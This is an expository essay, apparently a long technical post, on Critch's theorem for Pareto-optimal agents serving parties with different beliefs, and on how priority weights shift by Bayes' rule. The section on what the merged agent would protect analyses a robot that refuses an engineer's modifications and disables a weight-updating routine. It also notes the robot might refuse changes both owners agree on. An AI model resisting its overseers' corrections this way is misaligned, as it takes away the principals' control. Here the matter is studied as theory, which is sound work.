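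The robot escapes Mongin's theorem because it assigns no single value to the outcome "Alice gets the whole cake". That outcome is worth 30 if the coin landed on Alice's side and 0 if it landed on Bob's. Neither Alice nor Bob believes the coin exists. Critch calls the coin "merely a fiction", one that ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose utility the robot ought to pursue.

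## The rule that moves the weights

A robot that plans around the hidden coin has one prior and one utility function, so standard results about single decision-makers apply to it. Critch combined two of them, Bellman's principle and Bayes' rule, to work out how a Pareto-optimal agent must choose after each observation. The proof is short, and in a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch called it "just linear algebra" and said the only special thing about it was bothering to think about the question.

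### From the coin to the formula

We start with how probable a party considers a complete run of states, observations and actions. Under party j's POMDP, this is its probability for the first state, multiplied by three factors for every time step:

Pⱼ(observation | state) · π(action | history) · Pⱼ(next state | state, action)

The first and third factors come from the party's beliefs. The middle one, π, is the agreed policy and is the same for both parties. If we leave it out and sum over all the sequences of states that the party considers possible, we get the probability that the party gives to the observations, given the actions, written Pⱼ(o | a). Because π drops out, a party gains no weight by predicting what the agent will do. The forager's decision to walk to the valley is not evidence for either drive, though what it meets there may be.

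The next step is the weighted sum. The supporting-line argument still works when each axis uses a different party's probabilities, because a random choice between two policies averages a party's expected utilities whatever that party believes. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal in Critch's weaker sense exactly when it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. The subscript on each E means that the expectation uses that party's own prior.

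This sum is also the policy's expected utility in the mixture. Formally, a state of the mixture is a pair: a side of the coin, B, which is 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂, and an ordinary state from the model of the party on that side. B never changes. (Critch's printed definition multiplies the observation probabilities by the probability of the coin's side a second time. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give a definition without this slip.)

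By Bellman's principle, a policy is optimal for a single decision problem if and only if, after every history that can occur, its next action maximises expected utility given that history, assuming it also chooses optimally later. That choice does not depend on what the policy would have done after other histories. Critch and Russell point out that this holds even if utility depends on the whole sequence of states and is not a sum over steps.

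After a history h, the expected utility in the mixture is

P(B = 1 | h) · E₁[U₁ | h] + P(B = 2 | h) · E₂[U₂ | h]

so the probabilities of the two sides have taken the place of the initial weights. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

current weight of party j = wⱼPⱼ(o | a) / [w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a)]

A party's current weight is therefore proportional to its initial weight times the probability it gave to the observations, given the actions. Critch's theorem also holds in the other direction. If we pick any initial weights and work backwards from the last step, using this formula to choose the best action at each history, the resulting policy is Pareto optimal. The same proof works for more than two parties, with more terms in the sums.

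Filan asked why nobody had proved this before 2017. Critch guessed that researchers who study sequential decisions and those who study disagreement had not combined their subjects. But in economics, Hayashi had derived the same formula in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011) by requiring a society's judgement after an event to agree with the ranking it made beforehand. His model has no agent whose actions influence what it observes, but the weights move in the same way.

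### Two instructions in one formula

Critch reads two instructions out of the theorem. The agent must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It must also shift priority towards the party that predicted the observations better. On the forager's first morning, with equal initial weights, the two work together as follows:

| | Tracks | No tracks |
|---|---|---|
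| Food drive's probability | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Safety drive's probability | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Food drive's new weight | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Safety drive's new weight | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Weighted score of the far valley | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Weighted score of the near slope | 9.0 | 7.6 |

The forager visits the valley only if there are no tracks, which is the policy the drives preferred in advance under equal weights.

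The first instruction determines the numbers that go into the scores. If there are no tracks, the food drive puts the chance of a leopard at about 5% and the safety drive puts it at about 51%. The forager uses only the second figure to estimate the risk of injury, although the food drive has just made the better prediction. The food drive doesn't care about injuries, so its opinion about leopards affects the choice only through its weight. However many mornings the food drive wins, the forager still judges the valley's danger as the safety drive does, but gives that danger less weight.

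We usually treat a good forecaster differently, by starting to use their estimates for everyone's benefit. This arrangement can also waste information. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* argues that it gives socially worse results when the agent is better informed than the parties it serves, and suggests trying to unify their beliefs instead. If the forager had good independent evidence that there was no leopard, the policy would still make it estimate the safety drive's interests from the safety drive's prior, updated on what the forager observed.

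### Three observations in a row

Take two parties, A and B, with equal weights and an agent that observes "yes" or "no" each day. A always gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and B always gives it 0.5. After yes, yes and no, the weights have moved like this:

| Observation | A's probability | B's probability | Ratio of weights, A to B | Log-odds | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
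| Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.583 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.662 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.540 |

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. Since each observation multiplies this ratio by a likelihood ratio, it adds the logarithm of that likelihood ratio to the log-odds:

log(current wᴬ / current wᴮ) = log(initial wᴬ / initial wᴮ) + Σ log(likelihood ratio)

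Here each "yes" adds 0.34 and each "no" subtracts 0.51, so one "no" cancels about one and a half "yes" observations. The order of the observations doesn't matter. When the parties learn as they go, each term uses the probabilities they hold at that point. For example, the food drive gives 15% to a first set of tracks and 30% to a second.

In this form, a bargained advantage adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If A had negotiated twice B's weight at the start, its log-odds would be higher by 0.69 on every later day, the same as two extra "yes" observations would add. The initial weights don't guarantee either subagent a minimum weight later.

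A given step in log-odds changes the weights most when they are nearly equal. One "yes" takes A from 0.500 to 0.583, but it would take A only from 0.950 to 0.964. The weights move gradually like this unless a party gave zero probability to something that then happens. That party loses its whole weight at once, and no later observation can restore it, because every later weight is a multiple of zero. Signing with a prior that rules anything out is therefore risky.

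### When the weights stay put

If the parties share all their beliefs, every likelihood ratio is 1 and every term in the sum is zero, so the weights stay as the parties set them, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights stay fixed if the parties agree about what the agent will observe, even if they disagree about other things. Suppose the drives agreed about the leopard and its tracks but not about how often a leopard attacks. Seeing tracks would then not change the weights. But the forager would still use the safety drive's own attack rate to judge that drive's interests, so it would not be maximising the expectation of a single utility function under shared beliefs, which is what the agent does in Harsanyi's case. The weights would change once the forager went to the valley and could see whether it had been hurt.

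Shared beliefs are not quite enough if the parties discount the future at different rates and the agent recalculates their utilities each day, counting from that day onwards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* gives an example with a drive to play and a drive to work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by a tenth. With equal weights, playing today and working every day after that scores 3.2, while working every day from today scores 3.0, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice each morning, so it plays every day and scores a total of only 1.0.

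Hayashi's formula for this case multiplies each drive's weight by its discount factor every day. By the second morning, the work drive counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much as the play drive. On a scale where the play drive's weight is 1, starting work now scores 5.40 and playing for another day scores 5.36, so the agent keeps to its plan. The weights have changed even though neither drive has learned anything. Critch's theorem has no such shift because each utility function in it covers the whole sequence of states from the first day and already includes the discounting.

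### Why both parties sign

Before the first observation, A can work out what will happen to its weight. It will rise to 0.583 after "yes" and fall to 0.375 after "no". By A's own probabilities, the average is

0.7 × 0.583 + 0.3 × 0.375 ≈ 0.521

B's weight will fall to 0.417 after "yes" and rise to 0.625 after "no". B considers the two answers equally likely, so it also expects an average weight of about 0.521. Both parties start at 0.5 and expect to gain, although their weights always add up to 1. Someone who believed in the coin would give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and expect A's weight to stay at 0.5 on average.

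Hart and Rinott (2020) explain why this happens in *Posterior Probabilities*. Someone who believes a hypothesis expects evidence to raise an unsure observer's probability for it, unless the evidence is irrelevant to the hypothesis. In a merger, the observer is the merged agent, the believer is A, and the hypothesis is that A's model is true. A's probability for "yes" is 0.7/0.6 times the coin-believer's, and observing "yes" would multiply A's weight by the same factor. The same holds for every possible observation. A therefore gives more probability to the outcomes that raise its weight, and less to those that lower it, than the coin-believer does, who expects no change on average. Hart and Rinott note that the result had already been published, but none of the colleagues they asked had heard of it.

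But each party cares about outcomes, and weight is only a means to them. Suppose the agent divides a harvest between A and B, and each party's utility is the logarithm of its share. The weighted sum is greatest when each party's share equals its current weight. Fixed weights would give each party half. A considers the deal with moving weights as good as a guaranteed 51.1% share, and B considers it as good as a guaranteed 51.0%. These gains are small because A and B barely disagree. Alice and Bob, who disagree far more about the cake, expect much larger gains.

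In the interview, Critch gave a practical reason for wanting every such gain. Each party compares the proposed policy with its fallback, and the other side may not know how good that fallback is. If the policy leaves a possible improvement unused, it may fall just short of what one party could get alone, and the deal fails needlessly. He said the theorem describes what parties get if they pursue Pareto optimality in this way, and that he did not think they should do things that way.

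The expected gain also depends on whose beliefs we use. Hart and Rinott warn that someone with more information than the hypothesis includes may expect a loss instead. The safety drive's model allows a 30% chance that there is no leopard. A naturalist who knew there was none would expect tracks on only 10% of mornings, and so would expect the safety drive's weight to fall from 0.5 to about 0.43 after the first morning.

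### Only the agent's inputs count

The formula scores predictions of what the agent observes, whether or not anyone cares about those observations. Let "yes" mean that a heron is standing at the waterhole, and let A be the food drive and B the safety drive. A heron's presence gives the forager no information about baskets or injuries, but seeing one on the first morning still raises the food drive's weight to 0.583 and makes the forager slightly more willing to risk an injury.

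A party gains no weight for being right about things the agent never observes. The food drive could be right that there is no leopard, but its weight would rise only through tracks, injuries or other signs the forager can sense. The choice of sensors is therefore part of the bargain. Adding a heron detector would change how the weights move, even if the forager never used it to find food or avoid danger.

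### What the parties have to accept

Critch assumes that the parties have *common knowledge* of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They must also have finished learning from each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, his opinion is evidence for her, and she should update her prior before signing. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for his information, but the theorem does not cover such trades.

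Common knowledge is a strong assumption, and Critch himself has cast doubt on it. Filan raised Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs cannot disagree. Critch replied that people have neither. In his experience, people who keep talking about a disagreement always find that they had misunderstood it. His reply defends his use of differing priors, but it also counts against applying his theorem to people, because the theorem requires them to know exactly how they disagree.

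The parties also have to report their beliefs honestly, which the rule only partly encourages. One referee of the NeurIPS paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) thought the rule removed the temptation to cheat, since a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well. But in the harvest example, A does best to claim a probability of about 0.64 for "yes" instead of its real 0.7. It then wins a little less after "yes" and loses less after "no", which makes the deal as good to A as a guaranteed 51.4%, compared with 51.1% if it reports honestly. Critch lists incentives to misreport beliefs among the unsolved problems. Another referee doubted that parties could state their beliefs precisely enough, or that people would insist on Pareto optimality when a fairer deal was available.

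Two more assumptions concern the agent. It must have full memory, so that its policy can depend on every past observation and action. A forager that remembered only this morning's tracks could not add up the evidence from earlier mornings. The agent must also be able to pick a policy at random before it starts and then stick to it. Without this, the achievable points need not form a convex set. The compromise worth 4 to each party would then be Pareto optimal, although no choice of weights makes it the best policy.

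If an initial weight is zero, maximising the weighted sum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, as with the forager that stays at home. Critch's definition allows for this, but Critch and Russell use the stricter definition and still allow zero weights, so their version of the theorem is not quite right as printed. Requiring positive initial weights corrects it without excluding any strictly Pareto optimal policy, because with finitely many actions, observations and steps, each such policy maximises some weighted sum in which every weight is positive. Hayashi assumes the strict condition from the start and has positive weights throughout.

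Finally, the theorem assumes that once the agent is running, neither party can revise its policy, switch it off or act on the world separately. The policies it compares run from the first step to the last. Critch and Russell leave the case where the parties can intervene or act to future work, and note that real principals usually go on living in the same environment as their agents.

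## Whether the merged agent's goal has changed

When the drives shared their beliefs and had equal weights, the forager went to the valley whenever the chance of injury was below 20%, however many mornings had passed. When their beliefs differ, the threshold moves. In terms of the safety drive's estimate of the risk, one set of tracks lowers it to about 7%, and a first morning without tracks raises it to about 31%. The forager is still following the policy its drives agreed on at the start, although an observer who measured the threshold before and after would conclude that its goal had changed.

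Whether the merged agent's goal has changed depends on how we interpret the weights. Writers on the theorem have treated a weight as the running result of a series of bets, as a probability, and as a kind of money.

### Settling bets

Critch imagines that Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure they won't. Alice can offer Bob more weight if they don't appear in exchange for more weight if they do. Starting from equal weights, the formula gives Alice a weight of 0.82 if the Horsemen appear and 0.11 if they don't. A policy is not Pareto optimal if it leaves out a bet that both would accept. In his interview with Filan, Critch described the result as a system that "settles a little bet" at every time step.

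On this reading the goal stays the same, because the weights shift under terms fixed in advance, as when a bet is settled. Parties can make such bets without noticing. In the interview, Critch used the podcast itself as an example: a guest who wrongly trusts the recording software agrees to a plan he might otherwise refuse, in effect betting on the software and losing.

But are both parties always glad to bet? Alice and Bob are in the cake example, where each expects 27 instead of 20. Other cases are less friendly. Take A and B, who give "yes" probabilities of 70% and 50%, and let their agent choose once, after three observations. It has the same three options as before: a compromise worth 7 to each, or 10 for either party and nothing for the other. If the weights start equal, the agent picks A's favourite after three "yes" observations, B's favourite after three "no" observations, and the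 compromise otherwise:

| Policy | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always compromise | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Moving weights, starting at 0.50 and 0.50 | 7.84 | 6.50 |
| Moving weights, starting at 0.46 and 0.54 | 7.12 | 7.11 |

The policy in the second row is Pareto optimal, but B would rather have the permanent compromise. In the third row, A's lower starting weight produces a tie after three "yes" observations, and the agent breaks it with a lottery that gives A its favourite 30% of the time. Both parties gain under this policy. So the betting story fits policies whose starting weights came from a bargain that benefited both sides, but the theorem also covers policies that no such bargain would produce.

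### Learning how the coin landed

The hidden coin is a different reason to say that the goal is constant. When a red cake raises the robot's probability that the coin landed on Alice's side, the robot's single utility function stays the same, and only its estimate of whose utility counts changes.

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may have a reason to interfere with the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's policy affects which goal it can expect to end up with. If the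 parents are certain to give the same answer, the child learns the same goal whichever parent it asks. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

The hidden coin meets this stricter condition because it landed before the first step and no action can turn it over. Under the merged agent's own prior, its expected future weights equal its current weights, whatever it does. That alone would not rule out manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal that white wins, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than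 winning, so the agent makes the switch. The merged agent can't do the same, because the coin's side determines whose utility counts and no action can change that rule.

This protection depends on the formula scoring each party's predictions *given the agent's actions*. Suppose a designer left out that condition and also had the forager rate its plans by the weights it would end up with. The forager could then press false tracks into the mud, count them as ordinary tracks, and raise the safety drive's weight to 0.75. The near slope would score 9.0 at those weights, while looking honestly at the waterhole would score 8.15 on average. But at the equal weights the drives agreed on, always going to the slope scores only 8.0. Under the correct formula, both drives know the tracks are false and fully expect to see them, so the weights stay equal and the forager does better to look honestly.

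The forager may still go out of its way to collect evidence about the coin. Alice and Bob's robot would give up as much as 7 points of each owner's utility to see the colour of the cake, because the bet adds that much for each of them. The robot has the same reason to look as any agent that is unsure which action is best.

The view that the robot has learned something is harder to defend when we ask what it has learned. Critch notes that many people would call it a "type error" to mix "is" and "ought" as happens with the coin, even when each party keeps its own beliefs strictly separate from its values. But many people also feel that observing the world can answer moral questions, so he thinks a person might experience such a shift as discovering a moral truth.

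Two small changes to the examples suggest that such a feeling would be misleading. The first swaps the drives' priors, so that the food drive expects the leopard and the safety drive doesn't. Tracks at the waterhole now raise the weight of food. The tracks and the two goals are the same as before, but the forager draws the opposite conclusion about which goal matters. The tracks are evidence about leopards, and they bear on food or safety only because of which belief happened to come with which goal.

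Second, if we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight relative to Bob's, the robot makes all the same choices, but its initial probability for Alice's side of the coin is one third instead of one half, and a red cake raises it to 82% instead of 90%. We could not tell from the robot's behaviour which figures are right. On either scale, a red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and that factor measures only how much better Alice predicted the colour than Bob did.

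### Staking influence

The third reading treats weight as money. The *Kelly rule* tells a gambler what fraction of their wealth to bet in order to maximise the expected logarithm of that wealth. Betting everything on a favourable gamble maximises expected profit, but a single loss is ruinous. Over a long series of gambles, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than someone who follows a different rule. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write the rule for a ticket that costs m and pays 1 if an event happens. A gambler who gives the event a probability p above m should spend this fraction of their wealth on tickets:

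(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the gambler should instead bet a fraction (m − p)/m against the event.

Give A and B 50 coins each and let them bet on "yes". Their bets balance at a price of 0.6, which is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. A bets a quarter of its coins, 12.5, on "yes". B bets a sixth, about 8.3, on "no". The winner takes both stakes:

| | A's coins | B's coins |
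|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| After "yes" | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| After "no" | 37.5 | 62.5 |

Divided by 100, these coin totals equal the weights that Bayes' rule gave A and B after one observation. If they keep betting, two "yes" results and a "no" leave A with 54.0 coins, which again matches its weight of 0.540.

Abram Demski (2021), in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, gives an equivalent way to bet that makes the match easier to see. Each gambler puts all their coins on the table and divides them between the two outcomes according to their beliefs. A puts 35 on "yes" and 15 on "no", and B puts 25 on each. If the result is "yes", those who bet on it share the 100 coins in proportion to their bets, which is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. A therefore receives 35/60 of the coins, or 58.3.

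Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the match for any number of Kelly bettors. They also simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth and random beliefs. The market's forecast improved even though no bettor's beliefs changed. After 10 successes in 15 trials, the richest bettors were those who gave success a probability near two thirds, and the distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior.

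The same paper uses a standard result to show that the market forecasts almost as well as its best member. The market's total log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, exceeds that member's by at most log(1/w), where w is the member's initial share of the wealth. For two parties with equal weights, the limit is 0.69 in total, however many observations there are. The bound holds even if every bettor is wrong about how the world works. The merged agent's estimates of the coin are therefore useful for forecasting its own observations even though there is no coin.

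Gamblers who find the full Kelly bet too risky often bet a fixed fraction of it. If A and B bet half as much, A's share would rise only to 54.2% after "yes" and fall only to 43.8% after "no". In the harvest example, these smaller shifts in weight would leave both worse off, because the deal would be as good to each of them as a guaranteed 50.8%, slightly less than the full Kelly bet is worth to either.

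### Why a party would stake its weight

Demski finds it strange that the parties would bet this way. He thinks the main sensible reason to follow the Kelly rule is that your utility is logarithmic in what you stake, and a party's utility is rarely logarithmic in its weight. Usually it isn't even continuous, because small changes in the weights often do nothing until a tipping point, where the whole strategy changes. The formula doesn't reflect how a self-interested party would bet, which would be to ignore bets that can't change anything, avoid some tipping points and seek out others.

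The choice among three options illustrates his point. Suppose the weights started equal and the first two observations were "yes", so B's weight is now 0.338. If B could withdraw from the last bet, the agent would choose the compromise and B would be sure of 7. If B stays in, another "yes" lowers its weight to 0.267 and leaves it with nothing, while after a "no" the agent still chooses the compromise. B considers the two observations equally likely, so it expects only 3.5. A expects 9.1 if the bet goes ahead and 7 if it doesn't.

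B would refuse the bet if it could, but the bet raises the weighted sum the parties agreed to maximise. Before the first observation, A gave two "yes" results a probability of 49%, and B gave them 25%. On those probabilities, A's expected gain from the bet is 0.49 × 2.1, or about 1.03, which exceeds B's expected loss of 0.25 × 3.5, or about 0.88.

Demski considers agents that somehow solve all their bargaining problems and settle on a Pareto-optimal policy for themselves, without building a robot. He concludes that they bet for the common good, and he calls their bets altruistic because they make sense for the group but not for the individual who places them.

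"Altruistic" may be too strong. If the weights start at 0.46 and 0.54, B has a selfish reason to sign the whole policy, since it expects 7.11 instead of 7. After two "yes" results, B would still want to withdraw, because it would then expect 5.95 from staying and 7 from leaving, so it has to be unable to back out. B accepts the unattractive bet in exchange for a better one that it wins after three "no" results. Self-interest can thus explain why B signs the policy, but not each bet on its own.

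Even in the harvest example, where utility is logarithmic, the match with self-interest is imperfect. A does best by claiming to be less confident than it is, which is equivalent to betting slightly less than the Kelly bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price. That is reasonable in a large market, but with only two bettors, each stake moves the price noticeably.

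Others have tried to justify the Kelly rule without logarithmic utility. *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*, a reply to an earlier post by Demski, uses a form of averaging over time. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Kelly betting with Nash bargaining and, more tentatively, Bayesian updating as methods that tend to maximise an expected logarithm. But an argument from long series of bets can't fully explain the shifting weights in a merger, because the weights must shift in the same way even when the agent makes only one observation, as in the cake example.

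The agent also doesn't spend weight as it would money. Demski compares weight to a price or an exchange rate. If Bob's weight is 0.1 after a red cake, the robot would give up 9 points of his utility for 1 of Alice's. Reading weight as money therefore explains how the weights move but gives no reason to call them the agent's goal.

### What the merged agent would protect

Neither Critch nor Demski addresses whether the merged agent would freeze its weights or let someone else freeze them, so the answer here is an inference from the theorem. It also needs a wider model than Critch's, which assumes a clear divide between the machine's inner workings and its environment, so that no action can edit the machine.

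*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents whose every action also selects their next policy or utility function. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a single policy already specifies how the agent's behaviour will change with experience. By the same standard, the merged agent doesn't modify itself when its weights shift.

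How an agent edits itself depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. Such a forager would give the safety drive all the weight and get the maximum score of 10 on the near slope. An agent that doesn't account for how edits affect its later choices is indifferent to the edits and might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent foresees these effects and judges them by its present utility function, any edits it makes will leave its actions optimal by that function.

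To apply this to the merged agent, let Alice and Bob's robot divide two cakes, one after the other, and let each owner keep the same 90% and 10% forecasts for the second cake whatever colour the first one was. Suppose the first cake is red, so the weights are now 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Before the second cake arrives, an engineer offers to change how the robot handles its weights:

| Change to the robot | Alice expects from the second cake | Bob expects from the second cake | Robot's weighted score |
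|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 18 | 27.9 |
| Freeze the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Reset them to 0.5 and 0.5, then go on updating | 27 | 27 | 27.0 |

If the engineer changes nothing, the robot gives a second cake to Alice if it is red and splits it if it is green, because a green cake makes the weights equal again. This policy scores higher under the robot's objective than either of the engineer's offers. Alice would accept the freeze and Bob would accept the reset, each for selfish reasons, but the robot would turn down both. It would give up as much as 0.9 points of its weighted score to prevent either one.

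The freeze causes the same loss when measured by the original agreement. Before the first cake, each owner expects 54.9 from the two cakes together if the weights move freely, but would expect 54.0 if they knew that someone would freeze the weights after the first cake. Alice would gain from the freeze if the first cake was red, but she would lose much more if it was green. If someone froze the weights at 0.5 before the first cake, the robot would split both cakes, and each owner would get only 40.

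The robot would therefore protect the rule that updates its weights and what the rule needs: the owners' forecasts, their utility functions, and either the record of past observations or an equivalent summary. It has no reason to protect the current values of the weights. It could accept an edit that made its calculations faster without changing its choices, and Everitt and colleagues also regard such edits as harmless.

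This assumes that the robot's objective is the one with the hidden coin. Suppose instead that its builders make the equally weighted sum of utilities its goal, and add a separate routine that changes the weights after each observation. Before the first cake, the robot would calculate that a whole cake scores 15 whoever gets it, while a split one scores 20. It would see that the routine will lead it to stop splitting cakes, and would switch the routine off. Everitt and colleagues warn more generally that if learning changes an agent's utility function, an agent that judges by its present function will want to stop learning. Two robots could therefore start with the same weights and make the same first choice, yet one would let its weights change and the other would prevent it.

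Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it neglects a necessary means to a goal it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. If this argument is right, a merged agent that reset its weights would not be irrational. But if the robot selects actions by their expected score under the hidden-coin objective, it will reject the reset whether or not rationality requires it to.

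The robot should rarely resist a change that both owners want. As long as both have positive weight and have learned only what the robot has observed, the policy remains Pareto optimal by their updated beliefs, so no change could make both better off. But the owners may learn things that the robot can't observe, or come to want different things. They might then agree on a change that the robot would still refuse, because it judges by the beliefs and utilities they gave it at the start.

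## Where the weights end up

The updating rule adds one step to the log-odds on each of the forager's thousand mornings. The final weights depend on whether the steps tend in one direction on average and whether they shrink toward zero as the drives learn.

### When one party forecasts better

In the earlier example, A always gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and B always gives it 0.5. If the true probability is 0.7, the average step in A's favour is 0.7 × 0.336 for "yes" minus 0.3 × 0.511 for "no", or about 0.082.

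The *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far a forecast q lies from the true probability p. It is the average log score that the forecast loses per observation:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Since log(a/b) equals log(p/b) − log(p/a), the average step in A's favour is B's divergence minus A's. Here A's divergence is zero and B's is 0.082. With equal initial weights, the result is as follows:

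| Observations | A's weight if 70% are "yes" | Chance that B is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.5% | 35% |
| 30 | 92.2% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 2% |

B's predictions can do better for a while by luck, but the average total grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number. If 700 of the first thousand observations are "yes", B's weight has 35 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. By then the agent would give up practically any amount of B's utility for a tiny amount of A's.

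A strong bargaining position only delays this. If B had negotiated 99% of the weight at the start, A would typically catch up after about 56 observations.

The weight goes to the party whose forecasts are closest to the truth, even if those forecasts are wrong. If A had said 0.9 instead of 0.7, both parties would be wrong by 0.2, but A's divergence would be 0.154 against B's 0.082, because the log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. After 100 typical observations, B would hold about 99.9% of the weight without having learned anything about the true frequency.

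Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive the same sum for the wealth of traders with logarithmic utility and fixed beliefs. If one trader's beliefs are closest to the truth, that trader's share of the wealth approaches 100%, and prices come to reflect those beliefs, including their errors. In a merger, the same process selects the goal of the subagent whose forecasts of the agent's sensors were least inaccurate.

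### When both parties learn

The forager's drives revise their beliefs more readily than A and B do. Every morning, both drives update their probabilities for the same two hypotheses, a resident leopard or none. Let L be the probability of the whole record of tracks if there is a leopard, and N its probability if there is none. The food drive gave the record a probability of 0.1L + 0.9N, and the safety drive gave it 0.7L + 0.3N.

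If a leopard lives there throughout, L soon becomes much larger than N, and the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 0.1/0.7. If the weights started equal, the food drive's weight settles at 12.5%. If there is no leopard, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.3, and the food drive's weight settles at 75%. After only ten mornings, the food drive has 12.6% of the weight if there were six sets of tracks and 74.8% if there was one.

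The drives then agree about the leopard, but their weights remain changed. Suppose a new danger appears in the valley years later, and both drives estimate the same risk. With equal weights, the forager would still accept up to a 20% chance of injury. If there was no leopard, it now accepts up to 60%. If there was one, it accepts less than 3%.

The same calculation works when the parties consider a whole range of hypotheses. Say two learners watch a coin of unknown bias. The first has a uniform prior, written Beta(1,1), which spreads its probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. The second has a Beta(2,2) prior, which favours biases near the middle and has a density of 6p(1 − p) at bias p. After k "yes" observations out of n, the first expects the next "yes" with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) and the second with probability (k + 2)/(n + 4). Multiplying these forecasts together gives the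 ratio of the first learner's weight to the second's:

(n + 2)(n + 3) / [6(k + 1)(n − k + 1)]

If the true bias is 0.7, the ratio approaches 1/(6 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 1/1.26, so the first learner ends with about 44% of the weight and the second with 56%. After seven "yes" observations in ten, the first learner already has 44.8%. It would end with 40% if the coin were fair and 78% if the bias were 0.95. In general, the limiting ratio equals the ratio of the two prior densities at the true bias times the ratio of the initial weights.

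Even when the weights settle, one subagent can lose almost all of its weight. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an open lecture, simulates a sceptic who at first gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist who gives it 8/9. The coin comes up heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, both forecasts are near the truth. If the two had merged with equal weights, the sceptic's weight would by then have fallen to 1.7%, and it would be approaching a limit of 1.3%.

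### What the parties must agree is possible

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about learners like these in 1962, using a condition called *absolute continuity*. One party's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to another's if the first party gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the second party's beliefs. If this holds, the first party is certain that their probabilities will converge for all future events at once, including events that concern the whole infinite future. If it holds in both directions, both parties are certain of this. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, the parties have to agree on which events are possible. The condition is also close to necessary, according to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014).

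A and B fail the condition even though both consider every finite run of observations possible. A is certain that the long-run frequency of "yes" is 0.7, and B gives that event a probability of zero.

The proof uses the ratio that moves the weights. By B's own beliefs, the ratio of A's probability to B's should stay the same on average:

0.5 × (0.7/0.5) + 0.5 × (0.3/0.5) = 1

Joseph Doob proved that a quantity with this property that can't fall below zero must converge. Absolute continuity makes A certain that the limit is positive and finite. Once the ratio is close to such a limit, new observations can hardly move it, so the weights settle. The two parties must then be giving nearly the same probability to whatever comes next, which is why their opinions merge.

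The theorem describes what the parties expect, which may not be what happens. QuantEcon points out that it does not apply to a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65, because a prior spread smoothly over all biases gives zero probability to any single one. The two learners still converge, but proving this requires the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes how Bayesian estimates concentrate as data accumulate.

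Absolute continuity can also hold in only one direction. In an exercise from the same lecture, two learners start with equal weights. The first spreads its prior evenly over biases from 0 to 0.5, and the second spreads it evenly from 0 to 1. If the true bias is 0.3, the first learner's prior is twice as dense there, so it ends with two thirds of the weight. If the true bias is 0.7, the first learner's weight goes to zero, and is already below 0.01% after 100 observations of which 70 are "yes". The second learner's weight never falls below one third.

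### When a party learns too late

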